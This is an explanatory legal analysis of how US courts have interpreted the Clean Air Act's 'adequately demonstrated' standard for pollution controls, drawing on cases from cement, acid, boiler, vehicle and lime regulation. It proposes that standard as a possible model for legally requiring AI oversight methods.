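# "Adequately Demonstrated" Technology Standards in US Environmental Law as a Model for AI Oversight Requirements

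## What does "adequately demonstrated" mean in the Clean Air Act?

The Clean Air Act is the main federal law on air pollution in the United States. Congress gave it its modern form in 1970, when it added section 111. Under that section, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national emission limits for new industrial facilities such as power plants, steel mills and smelters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2022), these limits serve two purposes. They hold competing firms to the same baseline wherever they build, so that no state can attract polluting industry with laxer rules, and they keep clean air clean enough to absorb later growth.

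EPA sets each limit by working out how little a plant would emit if it used the best control system for its industry. The agency must first determine that the system "has been adequately demonstrated", and lawyers have disputed the meaning of those words since the early 1970s. A strict reading would confine EPA to controls that most plants already use, so the limits would change little. A very loose reading would let the agency base a limit on a promising laboratory result. The dispute continues. On 14 September 2026, EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon dioxide rule for power plants, on the ground that the rule relied on technology not available at the scale and pace required (EPA, 2026). Legislators considering artificial intelligence must similarly decide how much proof of a safeguard to require before they make companies match it.

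### The parts of the definition

The phrase "adequately demonstrated" appears in section 111(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which defines a "standard of performance". The standard is an emission limit that reflects the reduction "achievable through the application of the best system of emission reduction" that the EPA Administrator "determines has been adequately demonstrated". In making that determination, the Administrator must take into account "the cost of achieving such reduction", energy needs, and any effects on health and the environment other than through the air.

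A system is whatever a plant installs or does to emit less. Lawyers call the one EPA selects the best system of emission reduction, or BSER. It may be a single device or several together. EPA chose a fibre filter for acid mist from sulphuric acid plants, a combination of scrubbers, incineration, filtration and temperature control for kraft pulp mills, and a flare that burns off the gas for municipal landfills. The Supreme Court listed these examples in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). That case concerned EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015, which had treated a shift of electricity production from coal towards gas, wind and solar as part of the BSER for existing coal plants. The Court held that Congress had not given EPA that power. The Court declined to decide whether a system must always improve the performance of an individual plant.

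A system is adequately demonstrated when evidence shows that it works well enough to support an emission limit. Congress set no minimum number of plants or period of operation, and left the finding to the EPA Administrator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Key Historical Court Decisions Shaping EPA's Program Under the Clean Air Act*, courts have since held that a control need not be in routine use, but that the Administrator cannot rely on speculation.

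Section 111(j) suggests that a control can look likely to succeed and still not be adequately demonstrated. It allows the owner of a planned plant to request a temporary waiver to try out an innovative control. EPA may grant the waiver only if the control has not been adequately demonstrated but "will operate effectively" and has a "substantial likelihood" of cutting emissions more than the ordinary standard requires, or of matching that standard at lower cost. EPA may grant only as many waivers as it needs to find out whether the control works, and each must end within seven years of the grant or four years of the plant starting up, whichever comes first.

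Achievability applies to the emission limit that EPA derives from the system. For a limit to be achievable, plants across the source category (the class of facilities that EPA regulates together) must be able to meet it under the conditions they face. Suppose a filter removes 99 per cent of the dust at one new cement plant. EPA could be right that the filter is effective there and still set an unachievable limit by requiring 99 per cent everywhere, because plants that use different stone or fuel may be unable to meet it.

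Congress required EPA to take cost into account but set no ceiling and prescribed no method for weighing cost against cleaner air. According to the Congressional Research Service, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national Clean Air Act rules, has read that silence as leaving the agency a good deal of discretion. The parenthesis lists other effects because a control can fix one problem and create another. For example, a wet scrubber, which washes sulphur dioxide out of exhaust gas, produces sludge and draws power from the plant. EPA has to weigh both effects before it calls such a system the best.

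### From an industry to a number

EPA starts by listing a category of facilities if the Administrator judges that it causes or significantly contributes to air pollution that could reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. An industry gets a limit because of the danger it poses, but the strictness of the limit depends mostly on engineering and cost. Within a category, EPA may set different standards for different classes, types and sizes of plant.

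A recent rule on stationary combustion turbines, which burn gas or oil to generate power, shows how EPA chooses a BSER. In November 2024, EPA proposed new limits on the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions. According to EPA's *Stationary Gas and Combustion Turbines*, the proposal was based on combustion controls, which alter how the fuel burns, and selective catalytic reduction, an add-on that breaks down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. EPA called the add-on "cost-reasonable and widely used". But the final rule, published in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), kept catalytic reduction in the BSER for only one subcategory. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* identifies this subcategory as new, large turbines that run at more than 45 per cent of their capacity over twelve months. For all other turbines,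 the BSER is combustion controls alone. A control must be adequately demonstrated to be the BSER, but other factors can still rule it out for a given class of plant, even if it is widely used.

Once EPA has identified a BSER, it calculates what a plant using that system would still emit and sets that amount as the limit. If a hypothetical class of turbine emitted 100 units of a pollutant for a given amount of fuel, and the system reliably removed 80, the limit would be 20. EPA does this separately for each pollutant. In the turbine rule, it revised the nitrogen oxide limits for certain subcategories, according to its fact sheet *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), but found that the BSER for sulphur dioxide had not changed since the last review.

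EPA must do this work in public. Section 307 of the Act requires it to open a docket, a public file, no later than the day it proposes a rule. The docket must include the data behind the proposal and an account of how the agency obtained and analysed them. Anyone may then submit comments, data or documents. EPA must also hear oral presentations and keep the record open for thirty days afterwards for rebuttals. With the final rule, it must publish a response to each significant comment, criticism and new piece of data, and it may not base the rule, even in part, on information that it has not put in the docket by then. Trade secrets are a partial exception, because EPA can collect performance and cost data from companies but keeps confidential business information out of public view.

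Challengers have sixty days from a rule's publication in the Federal Register to petition the D.C. Circuit. The judges decide whether the rulemaking record can support the limit, and do not hold a fresh trial of the technology. The record consists of the data, comments and reasoning that EPA had before it when it decided. In general, the judges consider only objections that somebody raised with reasonable specificity during the comment period. They may reverse a rule that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, or return it to EPA for better evidence or explanation (a remand). If the record is thin, EPA can lose even when the control works well, and it cannot defend the rule with a convincing study that appears a month after the rule is final.

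### What the limit demands of a plant

EPA selects a control system when it sets an emission limit, but Section 111(b)(5) bars the agency, with one exception, from requiring a new plant to install that system or any other particular technology. The Supreme Court has said that a plant may generally meet the limit "any way it chooses". For example, a turbine operator who can meet it with a better burner does not need a catalyst. *Defining "Adequately Demonstrated"* (Adler and Stawasz, 2024), a New York University policy brief that favours a broad reading of EPA's powers, notes that plants may use cheaper methods if these cut emissions by as much. Summaries often blur this distinction. The Sabin Center, for instance, writes that EPA "requires" catalytic reduction for large turbines, although EPA requires only the emission level that catalytic reduction makes possible. The exception applies when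 a numerical limit is not feasible, in which case EPA may issue a work practice standard that prescribes equipment or procedure.

Section 111(b) applies to new plants and to old ones whose owners modify them in ways that increase emissions. A plant counts as new if its construction began after EPA published the proposed rule, so a developer may have to design around an emissions limit that could still change.

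Under section 111(d), which covers existing plants, EPA again chooses a BSER and decides how much the states must reduce emissions. Each state then writes a plan with enforceable limits for its own plants, and may consider how many years of useful life a plant has left. This BSER can differ from the one for new plants. Fitting equipment into a working plant usually costs more than building it in from the start, so EPA raises its cost estimates by a "retrofit difficulty factor", as Adler and Stawasz note. EPA can use section 111(d) only for emissions that the Act's programmes on air quality and hazardous pollutants do not already cover. Before the Clean Power Plan, it had used the section for only four pollutants from five source categories.

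EPA must review each new-source standard at least every eight years and revise it if appropriate, unless it determines from readily available information on how well the standard works that a review is not appropriate. The original 1970 text only permitted revision "from time to time", according to *Brief of Amicus Curiae Thomas C. Jorling in Support of Respondents*. Jorling took part in the drafting as a Senate committee lawyer. When EPA revises a standard, it must consider the results of plants that have done better than the current limit, so strong performance by some plants can lead to a tighter limit for later ones. Reviews often run late. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Sierra Club sued in 2022 over the overdue turbine review, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *Proposed Consent Decree Addresses EPA's Failure to Modernize National Pollution Limits* (2023) describes the settlement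 EPA then proposed, which would require it to carry out the review.

### Limits based on health alone

Congress took the opposite approach in the same Act's national ambient air quality standards, which cap the concentration of six common pollutants, including lead and ozone, in outdoor air. EPA must set these standards at a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. According to EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance*, the agency sets them solely on grounds of health and welfare. It may not consider the cost of compliance or whether anyone knows how to comply.

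Industry challenged that rule in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), arguing that an expensive standard could itself damage health by closing down whole industries and impoverishing workers and consumers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices reasoned that Congress had expressly allowed EPA to consider costs in other parts of the Act, so they would not infer the same permission from ambiguous wording in this part.

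A health-based standard may set a goal that is out of reach for years. Congress first wanted the air quality standards met by 1977 and has since extended the deadlines several times. A section 111 limit should be achievable from the start, because EPA derives it from what a working system can do, but a plant that complies may still cause harm. If the best demonstrated control removes half of a pollutant, the limit permits the other half. An AI rule based on this model would have the same weakness, since a company could match the best proven safeguard and still run a dangerous system.

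### Oversight of AI systems

For AI, the counterpart of a pollution control is an oversight method, which is any procedure for checking, correcting or training an AI system's behaviour. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to write changes to its payment software, and an engineer reads every change before it goes live. This review is an oversight method, and it works as long as the engineer can follow the code. If the system begins to produce changes too long and intricate for any engineer to follow, the bank might have a second AI model search each change for faults and give the engineer a short test that exposes each fault it finds. The engineer can run these tests without understanding the whole change. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods like this, which they intend to keep working when the AI is more capable than the people or models checking it. As with a scrubber,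 experiments are needed to find out whether a given method works as intended.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, largely decide for themselves which oversight methods to use. A method may consume computing power, delay a release or block useful work by mistake, so a developer can have commercial reasons not to use it even when the research behind it is good. Power companies have had similar reasons not to install scrubbers. Their reluctance does not decide whether a technology qualifies under section 111, because the statute requires demonstration and does not mention adoption, and because anyone, including a university laboratory, may submit data to the docket. The wording of section 111 does not rule out basing a power plant standard on research that no power company has adopted, and a legal requirement for AI oversight might likewise rest on research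 that no developer has adopted. It is harder to determine how far results from a laboratory, or from a handful of sites, can substitute for experience across an industry.

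## How widely used must a pollution control be before it can be required?

EPA can base an emission limit on a pollution control that is not yet widely used. The D.C. Circuit has upheld a limit that EPA derived from a system running at a single American plant. It has also upheld a limit for a class of boilers when EPA had no data on how the control performed on boilers of that class. But the court has required EPA to start from a control that works somewhere and to explain why it will work at the regulated plants by the compliance deadline. The court set out the main principles in 1973, when it first had to interpret "adequately demonstrated", a phrase Congress had left unexplained.

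### What Congress wrote in 1970

In 1970 the House and the Senate passed different bills, which Judge Harold Leventhal (1973) compared in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*. The House bill would have required the government to give "appropriate consideration to technological and economic feasibility". The Senate bill called for the greatest reduction achievable with the "latest available control technology". A conference committee from both chambers wrote the present definition as a compromise that followed neither bill's language, and did not discuss it in its report.

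Courts and advocates have therefore turned to the House and Senate committee reports on each chamber's bill. The Senate committee explained that "available" technology need not be "in actual routine use somewhere", as long as companies could install it in new plants. Adler and Stawasz point out that the committee also wanted the standards to give industry an incentive to work towards "constant improvement" in pollution control. The House committee warned that a "purely theoretical or experimental" technology does not count as available.

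These statements are compatible, since a filter that runs well at two plants out of two hundred is neither in routine use nor purely experimental and would satisfy both committees. It is less clear whether they would accept a control that has worked only in a pilot plant, or one that has worked at full size but fallen slightly short of the level EPA wants to require. Both committees were explaining the word "available", which Congress left out of the final definition. Adler and Stawasz argue that the Senate committee's point applies at least as strongly to "demonstrated". That is debatable, because a company can offer a device for sale before anyone has shown that it works.

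### A single working plant

The cement industry's trade association challenged EPA's 1971 limit on dust from new kilns, the furnaces that heat limestone and clay to make cement. EPA had set the limit at 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material, relying mainly on tests of kilns with fabric filters. The association argued that a limit could not rest on an "adequately demonstrated" system unless some existing plant could meet it.

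Leventhal disagreed. He reasoned that Section 111 standards apply to new plants, so EPA should consider "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future" and is not limited to the current state of the art. This also let him reconcile the two committee reports, because he read the House committee's warning to mean only that EPA must adequately demonstrate that there will be "available technology". EPA therefore needs its evidence when it adopts a rule, but the technology may become available later.

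Leventhal still sent the cement rule back to EPA because the agency had disclosed its test data late and had not answered an engineer's criticism of the data. After EPA responded, the D.C. Circuit upheld the cement limits against a second challenge in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

The D.C. Circuit distinguished a demonstrated system from an achievable limit in *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). A demonstrated system has been shown to be "reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient", and EPA can reasonably expect it to control pollution without becoming "exorbitantly costly in an economic or environmental way". An achievable limit is one the system can meet. The limit may not be purely theoretical or experimental, but the industry need not be meeting it routinely when EPA adopts it. EPA can therefore set a limit that a proven system has reached only some of the time. The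 House committee had used "theoretical or experimental" to describe technology, whereas the judges used it to describe the level of the limit.

The case concerned plants that make sulphuric acid. Most of them burn sulphur, convert the resulting sulphur dioxide with a catalyst and absorb the product in acid, but some sulphur dioxide leaves the stack unconverted. A dual absorption plant first passes this leftover gas through a second converter and absorption tower. By March 1972, companies had designed or built 76 such plants worldwide, but only one was running in the United States when EPA did its tests. EPA set the limit at 4.0 pounds of sulphur dioxide per ton of acid. The court upheld the limit, even though the American plant had often exceeded it when running near full capacity.

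This ruling gives weaker support for relying on one plant than it might seem to, because the acid makers agreed that dual absorption was the best system for plants burning pure sulphur. They disputed only the numerical limit, which most of the companies that commented wanted to raise to 6.5 pounds. The court's treatment of scrubbers gives stronger support. For acid plants that recycle refinery waste, EPA relied on a scrubber that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust with a sodium sulphite solution, and the acid makers disputed that choice. When EPA tested the scrubber in March 1971, the only active recycling plant in the country that had one was in Paulsboro, New Jersey. The judges accepted the results as adequate evidence that plants could achieve the limit.

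The same opinion covered coal-fired power plants. At one plant, a lime scrubber nearly met EPA's sulphur dioxide limit. The judges found no clear error in the limit, because EPA also had test results from prototypes, as well as predictions and guarantees from equipment makers for plants under construction. They did not object to the small number of installations, but they returned both scrubber rules to EPA for other reasons, including that the agency had not properly considered the liquid waste and sludge that scrubbers produce and had made no allowance for startups and breakdowns.

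### Evidence from another industry

A control may have a good record in one industry before anyone has tried it in another. In its first rules, EPA was cautious about assuming that success would carry over. By the court's figures, it allowed cement kilns 0.03 grains of dust per cubic foot of exhaust gas, but allowed power plants 0.10 and incinerators 0.08. EPA explained that companies had not used fabric filters on coal-fired power plants or incinerators. When the cement makers complained of unfair treatment, Leventhal replied that EPA could judge each industry on its own facts, though evidence from one industry could still bear on what was technically possible in another.

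Dual absorption worked at plants that burned pure sulphur, but the judges in *Essex* found no data showing that it would work at plants that recycled waste, where the gas contains less sulphur dioxide and oxygen. EPA's limit for the recycling plants therefore depended on the scrubber. Even within a single industry, EPA could not treat a system as demonstrated for one kind of plant merely because it worked at another.

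EPA relied much more heavily on evidence from elsewhere in a 1998 rule on nitrogen oxides from new boilers. It based the limits on combustion controls together with selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia is injected into the exhaust gas in the presence of a catalyst. EPA later proposed the same pairing for turbines. For every million British thermal units of heat from the fuel, the rule allowed 0.15 pounds of nitrogen oxides from utility boilers, which generate electricity for power companies, and 0.20 pounds from industrial boilers. According to Adler and Stawasz, only seven coal-fired units in the United States had the catalytic system at the time, all of them owned by electric utilities. EPA had no emissions data from coal-fired industrial boilers using it.

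In *Lignite Energy Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), the challengers argued that EPA had failed to demonstrate a catalyst system for removing nitrogen oxides from the emissions of any coal-fired industrial boiler. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit because EPA had good reasons to apply data from utility boilers to industrial boilers. The two kinds of boiler are similar in design, and combustion controls can cut nitrogen oxides to similar levels in both, so the catalyst would have about the same amount left to remove. The challengers objected that the load on an industrial boiler fluctuates widely, which might make the catalyst less effective. EPA answered with results from utility boilers that had run under a "wide range of operating conditions", including load changes like those of industrial boilers. The industrial limit was also a third higher than the utility limit,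 which left some room for error, although the court did not rely on the difference.

The judges allowed similar inferences about fuel. EPA had no American data on catalytic reduction at boilers burning lignite, a low-energy coal, but the court accepted data from American boilers burning high-sulphur coal and foreign boilers burning lignite as enough. The court also reasoned that if a boiler burning only coal could meet the limit, so could one burning coal and a fuel that produces less nitrogen oxide. But it said EPA may not fill gaps in the data with "mere speculation or conjecture".

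Lawyers disagree about how much this decision permits. Opponents of EPA's 2024 carbon dioxide rule argued that both sides in *Lignite* had accepted that catalytic reduction was adequately demonstrated. In *Final Brief of the Institute for Policy Integrity*, filed in support of EPA, Adler and Schwartz (2024) replied that the challengers in *Lignite* had denied this for industrial boilers. The opinion confirms that they had. For utility boilers, however, the challengers mainly objected to the cost, and EPA had direct measurements showing that the equipment worked. The case is therefore good support for transferring a control from machines on which it clearly works to similar machines elsewhere, but it would help EPA less if the control's record in the first industry were in doubt.

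When the judges in *Lignite* wrote that EPA's new-source standards "are not technology-forcing", they probably meant that the limit did not force operators to depend on one particular device. The remark comes in a passage about advances in combustion controls, which would leave less for the catalyst to remove. It seems to point towards a stricter test because "technology-forcing" usually describes rules requiring performance that industry does not yet routinely achieve. But the same court had called the Clean Air Act a technology-forcing statute in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), as Adler and Stawasz note. It had also allowed EPA to count on better design and operation if the agency had substantial evidence that the improvements were feasible.

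### Limits on prediction

The D.C. Circuit's rules on forecasting began with *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about cars. In section 202 of the Act, which covers vehicle emissions, Congress itself set the limit. In 1970 it required manufacturers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from 1975 models by at least 90 per cent from the levels permitted in 1970. A manufacturer could apply for a one-year suspension, but had to establish, among other things, that effective control technology was "not available" or had not been available for long enough. Under section 111, by contrast, EPA sets the limit and must determine that a system "has been adequately demonstrated".

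Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester applied for suspensions in 1972, and EPA refused. Leventhal, who also wrote this opinion, described the evidence. Manufacturers and their suppliers had run about 500 test vehicles. Only one car had met both limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles, the distance over which the Act required compliance. EPA estimated the missing results by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. It then adjusted the result upwards because production cars might perform worse than prototypes, and downwards because owners could replace the catalyst once. General Motors had not fitted any of its test cars with the system that EPA considered most effective, so EPA estimated how those cars would perform with a converter that other manufacturers, mainly Ford, had tested.

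The manufacturers argued that EPA could consider only technology that existed when they applied. Leventhal rejected this argument because companies needed about two years to prepare for production, and their own engineers had admitted that they could keep improving the technology during that time. EPA could therefore base a forecast on "known elements" of existing catalytic converters, but it could not engage in what he called "crystal ball" inquiry. It needed a reasoned basis for any refinement it assumed engineers would make.

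How much EPA can assume depends partly on lead time, the period between the adoption of a rule and the date by which firms must comply. Leventhal applied the same reasoning to section 111 in the cement case, where he called the two tests analogous. He said EPA had less latitude to predict because the cement limits applied to new plants immediately than it would have had if they had applied a year or two later. For example, if a filter removes 95 per cent of dust today and its makers expect to reach 98 per cent within three years, EPA could defend a 98 per cent limit that took effect in four years more easily than one that took effect next month. It would still have to show why the improvement was likely.

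Long lead times do not always mean that EPA is waiting for better technology. Adler and Stawasz cite a 1997 rule on hospital waste incinerators that gave states until September 2002 to have controls in place. A company may need years to get permits for and build a control that already works well. If EPA allows time only for permits and construction, it does not have to predict technical progress.

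In *International Harvester*, the manufacturers had the initial burden of showing that technology was unavailable. But EPA had relied on its own forecast to reject their applications for a suspension, and the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had to give a reasoned explanation of how reliable its method was. The need for an explanation was greater because EPA had not followed the method that independent experts at the National Academy of Sciences recommended for the General Motors cars. The Academy's committee had found that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". The need was also greater because wrongly refusing a suspension could do more harm than wrongly granting one. The court sent the decision back to EPA.

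George Allen, an EPA official, had made the opposite argument about mistakes. He said that if EPA suspended the standards and the technology turned out to exist, the agency probably could not undo the suspension, but if it refused and nobody could meet the standards, it could relax them later. Leventhal saw a serious problem with relaxing them late. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the emission controls of the time made cars drive worse. If Ford prepared its cars for the strict standard and EPA then lowered it to a level General Motors could reach, Ford would have the less attractive cars because it had done better on pollution. A year's delay, by contrast, would probably do little environmental harm. According to the National Academy, the 1974 standards already required cuts of 80 per cent in hydrocarbons and 69 per cent in carbon monoxide compared with uncontrolled cars. Drivers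 who disliked the 1975 models might also keep their older, dirtier cars for longer.

The balance may be different for factories and power plants. A plant that opens under a lenient limit can run for decades, so excessive caution may do more harm than one extra year of dirtier cars. But an unachievable limit can stop companies from building at all. EPA cannot solve this problem by adopting a doubtful limit and then excusing the plants that miss it. In the cement case, Leventhal warned that using enforcement discretion too broadly would postpone the question of available technology until enforcement, which section 111 does not provide for. He also repeated the point from the car case that EPA should estimate how far off its prediction might be.

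The court said more about what a good forecast contains in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1981), another case under the vehicle provisions, this time about soot from diesel cars. EPA's limit for 1985 models depended on the trap-oxidiser, a filter that catches soot and burns it off, which engineers were still developing. The judges held that EPA could rely on the device if the agency answered any theoretical objections, identified the major technical steps that remained, and gave plausible reasons for believing that manufacturers could complete each step in time. EPA did not have to rebut every suggestion that unspecified difficulties might arise in practice.

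The diesel case is an uncertain guide to section 111. Congress had told EPA to base the diesel limits on technology that the Administrator determines "will be available", so EPA had to make a forecast. Under section 111, a list of the remaining steps would still help judges assess a prediction, because they could compare each step with the evidence and the time allowed. The list alone would not show that a system "has been adequately demonstrated".

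### Objections to looking ahead

The simplest argument against forecasts under section 111 is that the words "has been" limit EPA to considering what has already happened. Two other provisions support this reading. Congress wrote "will be" in the diesel provision, where it wanted EPA to look ahead, and under the waiver provision in section 111(j), a control can seem likely to "operate effectively" and still lack adequate demonstration. Leventhal also introduced a future tense that the definition lacks when he wrote that EPA must demonstrate that there will be available technology. But Congress added the diesel and waiver provisions in 1977, four years after the D.C. Circuit had adopted its forward-looking reading, and it kept "has been adequately demonstrated" when it revised section 111 that year.

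The argument is sound for the control system, because "has been" refers to the system. The limit only has to be "achievable", so plants need not have met it already. The text therefore requires a control that has been shown to work, but allows EPA to forecast what plants can achieve with it. The section 111 cases fit this reading. In the cement, acid and boiler cases, EPA could point to at least one installation in commercial operation. It had to predict that the control would perform somewhat better, or more consistently, or on a different type of plant. None of those decisions upheld a limit based on a control that had worked only in a laboratory.

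Adler and Stawasz add that Congress knew how to tie limits to existing practice. For hazardous air pollutants, it required limits for existing plants to be at least as strict as what the best-performing 12 per cent of plants achieve. Congress wrote that rule in 1990, so it shows little about what the drafters of 1970 intended. It does show that Congress can explicitly base limits on current performance, and section 111 contains no such requirement.

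The old decisions may also have lost some authority. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute from 1984 until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Shortly before that ruling, Adler and Stawasz argued that such a change should not affect the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 111, because the judges reached it in 1973 by interpreting the statute themselves. Adler and Schwartz also argue that the phrase "the Administrator determines" gives EPA discretion over technical judgments. But the Supreme Court is not bound by the D.C. Circuit's decisions and could adopt a narrower reading, as EPA has done since 2025.

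It is less clear how far the forward-looking reading extends to existing plants. Leventhal justified it by noting that section 111 standards applied to new plants, and the court's later decisions on adequate demonstration also concerned new plants. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, has argued that those decisions therefore carry less weight for existing plants. Adler and Schwartz answer that the same definition covers both, and that Congress brought the rules for the two closer together in 1977 by replacing "emission standards" with "standard of performance" in the provision on existing plants. This is persuasive about what counts as a demonstrated system, but it does not settle what is achievable, because an old plant may have no room for a control that engineers could design into a new one.

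## What test evidence did the courts demand?

The D.C. Circuit has cared less about how many plants EPA tested than about whether the agency could explain why the results applied to other plants. It upheld one limit even though the only American plant using the system failed to meet it in most full-load readings, and it rejected another even though three of the six plants tested met it consistently. The court developed this approach between 1973 and 1981, in disputes over particular measurements at cement, acid, lime and power plants.

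### Cement tests that nobody outside EPA could check

EPA supported its cement limit of 0.30 pounds per ton with two short series of tests. As Leventhal recounted, a contractor tested a kiln with a fabric filter at the Dragon Cement plant in Pennsylvania in April 1971 and measured 0.20 pounds. EPA had picked the plant because it was reportedly among the twelve best controlled in the country. In October, after proposing the limit, EPA had a second kiln tested in Oregon, where three runs gave 0.535, 0.361 and 0.291 pounds. EPA then dropped one sampling technique from its official method and, using the revised method, put the Oregon kiln below 0.30 pounds.

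EPA adopted the limit in December 1971 but did not release the details of either test until April 1972. A cement company gave the data to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed emission controls for cement plants, who said that two figures in the Dragon results could not both be true. Limestone gives off carbon dioxide when heated, and about 35 per cent of the raw material normally leaves a kiln in that form. Striker calculated that the carbon dioxide in the measured exhaust could have come from only 22 tons of raw material an hour, but the contractor had reported 44. He concluded that the contractor had measured only about half of the exhaust gas. If so, the kiln had emitted about 0.404 pounds of dust per ton, well over the limit.

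The D.C. Circuit returned the record to EPA in October 1972 so the agency could consider this analysis. EPA added it to the file without comment. In the 1973 decision, Leventhal said the judges were not competent to decide whether Striker was right, but EPA had to answer him. The agency need not reply to every complaint about its tests. A critic has to show why an alleged mistake might have changed the result, and Striker had done that by calculating a corrected figure.

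The court also told EPA to address several of the cement makers' other objections. The contractor never sampled for longer than 30 minutes at Dragon, although plants would have to meet the limit on a two-hour average. The contractor noted by hand that the filter at Dragon was too small and was holding back production, but EPA's rules required compliance tests at full production. In Oregon, the contractor stopped sampling whenever bags leaked or equipment broke down. The Dragon kiln used a dry process, while 110 of the country's 179 cement plants in 1967 used a wet process, which mixes the raw material with water. T. E. Kreichelt, who wrote a government study that EPA cited, thought wet kilns could probably meet the limit too, but suggested three successful tests for each variation of the process. The court took his point seriously but did not require three tests.

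The judges also doubted EPA's method for measuring smoke. A separate part of the rule limited the plume's opacity, or how much light it blocks, to 10 per cent as judged by trained observers. In a government trial, six inspectors had rated a plume that blocked no light. All six rated it above zero, and three put it above 20 per cent. EPA had to show that people could judge 10 per cent with reasonable accuracy. It later raised the cement opacity limit to 20 per cent.

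In court, EPA's lawyers defended the dust limit by saying that the tests had not been its primary basis. Leventhal replied that lawyers cannot substitute new reasons for the ones the agency gave. He added that EPA could have justified the limit without tests of existing plants, by extrapolating from older data and calling on experts and equipment makers. But once EPA had chosen to rely on tests, it had to defend them, and it did so successfully after the remand.

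### Full load and breakdowns at acid plants

In *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judges gave minimal weight to EPA's own tests of dual absorption at American Cyanamid's Warners plant. Emissions in three runs were below 2.0 pounds of sulphur dioxide per ton of acid, less than half the limit of 4.0, but the plant was running at about 52 per cent of capacity, and EPA's rules required compliance tests at maximum production. The judges also discounted reports of low emissions from European plants because they did not know how close to capacity those plants were running.

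The company's own records contained nineteen readings taken near full capacity. Three were at or below the limit, at 2.7, 3.5 and 4.0 pounds, and the nineteen averaged about 4.6. The judges thought this was enough to uphold the limit, noting that the plant was designed for emissions of around 6.5 pounds and that Congress wanted new plants controlled to the "maximum practicable degree".

This is a generous reading of the data, because a plant that kept averaging 4.6 pounds would exceed a 4.0-pound limit most of the time. The decision makes sense only if engineers designing a plant for 4.0 pounds would do better than engineers who had aimed for 6.5, an assumption the judges left unstated. The evidence for the scrubber at the Paulsboro recycling plant was much stronger. Two tests at or near full capacity gave 2.59 and 2.85 pounds.

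Acid makers and power companies also complained that EPA had never shown that plants could meet the limits during startup, shutdown or breakdowns. EPA's acting head had conceded in August 1972 that even well-run plants would sometimes exceed the limits at such times, and the agency had been relying on lenient enforcement to deal with this. The court held that the record did not support a limit "never to be exceeded" and sent the rules back to EPA. It pointed to a regulation the agency had already proposed, under which unavoidable excesses would not normally count as violations if the operator reported them.

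### Did the tested lime plants represent the industry?

The D.C. Circuit's *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1980) is the main authority on what tests at a few plants can prove about the rest. Lime makers heat limestone in rotating kilns, and the hot exhaust carries out dust. In 1978 EPA limited the dust from new kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of limestone, less than a third of what the average state allowed. The agency believed plants could meet the limit with any of three controls: fabric filters, high-pressure wet scrubbers, or electrostatic precipitators, which give the dust an electric charge and collect it on metal plates.

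EPA had visited 39 plants that it already thought were well controlled. It chose six of them for testing, partly because observers could see little dust coming from the stacks. Three met the limit consistently, a fourth met it only when running below capacity, and two exceeded it. The lime makers' trade association argued that these results did not show that plants across the country could meet the limit continuously.

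Judge Patricia Wald agreed, although she wrote that no single objection would have been enough. In her view, EPA had to identify the conditions that might substantially affect emissions or how the controls worked. If it relied on tests, it also had to choose or use the results in a way that gave some assurance that the whole industry could meet the limit across the range of those conditions. Wald found that EPA had neglected five conditions.

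| Condition | Why it might matter | What EPA had |
|---|---|---|
| Size and chemistry of the limestone | Smaller stone generally gives off more dust | No data on stone size at the tested plants, and no description of the stone at one of them |
| Production level and gas speed | At one plant, going from 100 to 135 per cent of design capacity doubled emissions, while going down to 75 per cent cut them by only 8 per cent | Figures for each kiln, but no analysis of their significance |
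| Amount of dust | In the industry's data, dust ranged from 6 to 35 per cent of the weight of lime produced | An unexplained figure of 22 to 25 per cent for three of the test kilns |
| Use of coal, and its sulphur content | Coal changes the chemistry of the dust, and so how well a precipitator collects it | No tests of precipitators on coal-burning kilns |
| Size of the dust particles | Precipitators and filters catch fine particles less well | No data |

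EPA could conclude that some of these conditions made no difference, as long as it explained why. But it had contradicted itself on the amount of dust. It presented two dusty test kilns as difficult cases, which implies that more dust makes the limit harder to meet, but it had also told the industry that the amount of dust leaving a fabric filter hardly depends on the amount entering it.

The gap in the evidence on coal was more serious. EPA expected that by 1986 half of new lime-making capacity would have only high-sulphur coal to burn, and that the average sulphur content could reach 3 per cent. The two coal-burning kilns that met the limit used coal with 0.6 and 0.92 per cent sulphur, while the two that failed used coal with 1.3 and 1.86 per cent. Four kilns are too few to show that sulphur caused the failures, especially as one of the failing kilns had a low-pressure scrubber that EPA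 considered inferior. But EPA had these figures and did not discuss them.

At a meeting in April 1976, lime makers told EPA that limestones from different places produce particles of different sizes. EPA offered to reconsider the limit or test more plants if they supplied data, but they never did. Their association later admitted that it had found no evidence that particle size affected collection. One study in the record suggested that a fabric filter catches 99.8 per cent of five-micron particles and 99 per cent of one-micron particles. Wald remarked that this decline might not be very great, though the share of dust that gets through is five times as large for the finer particles.

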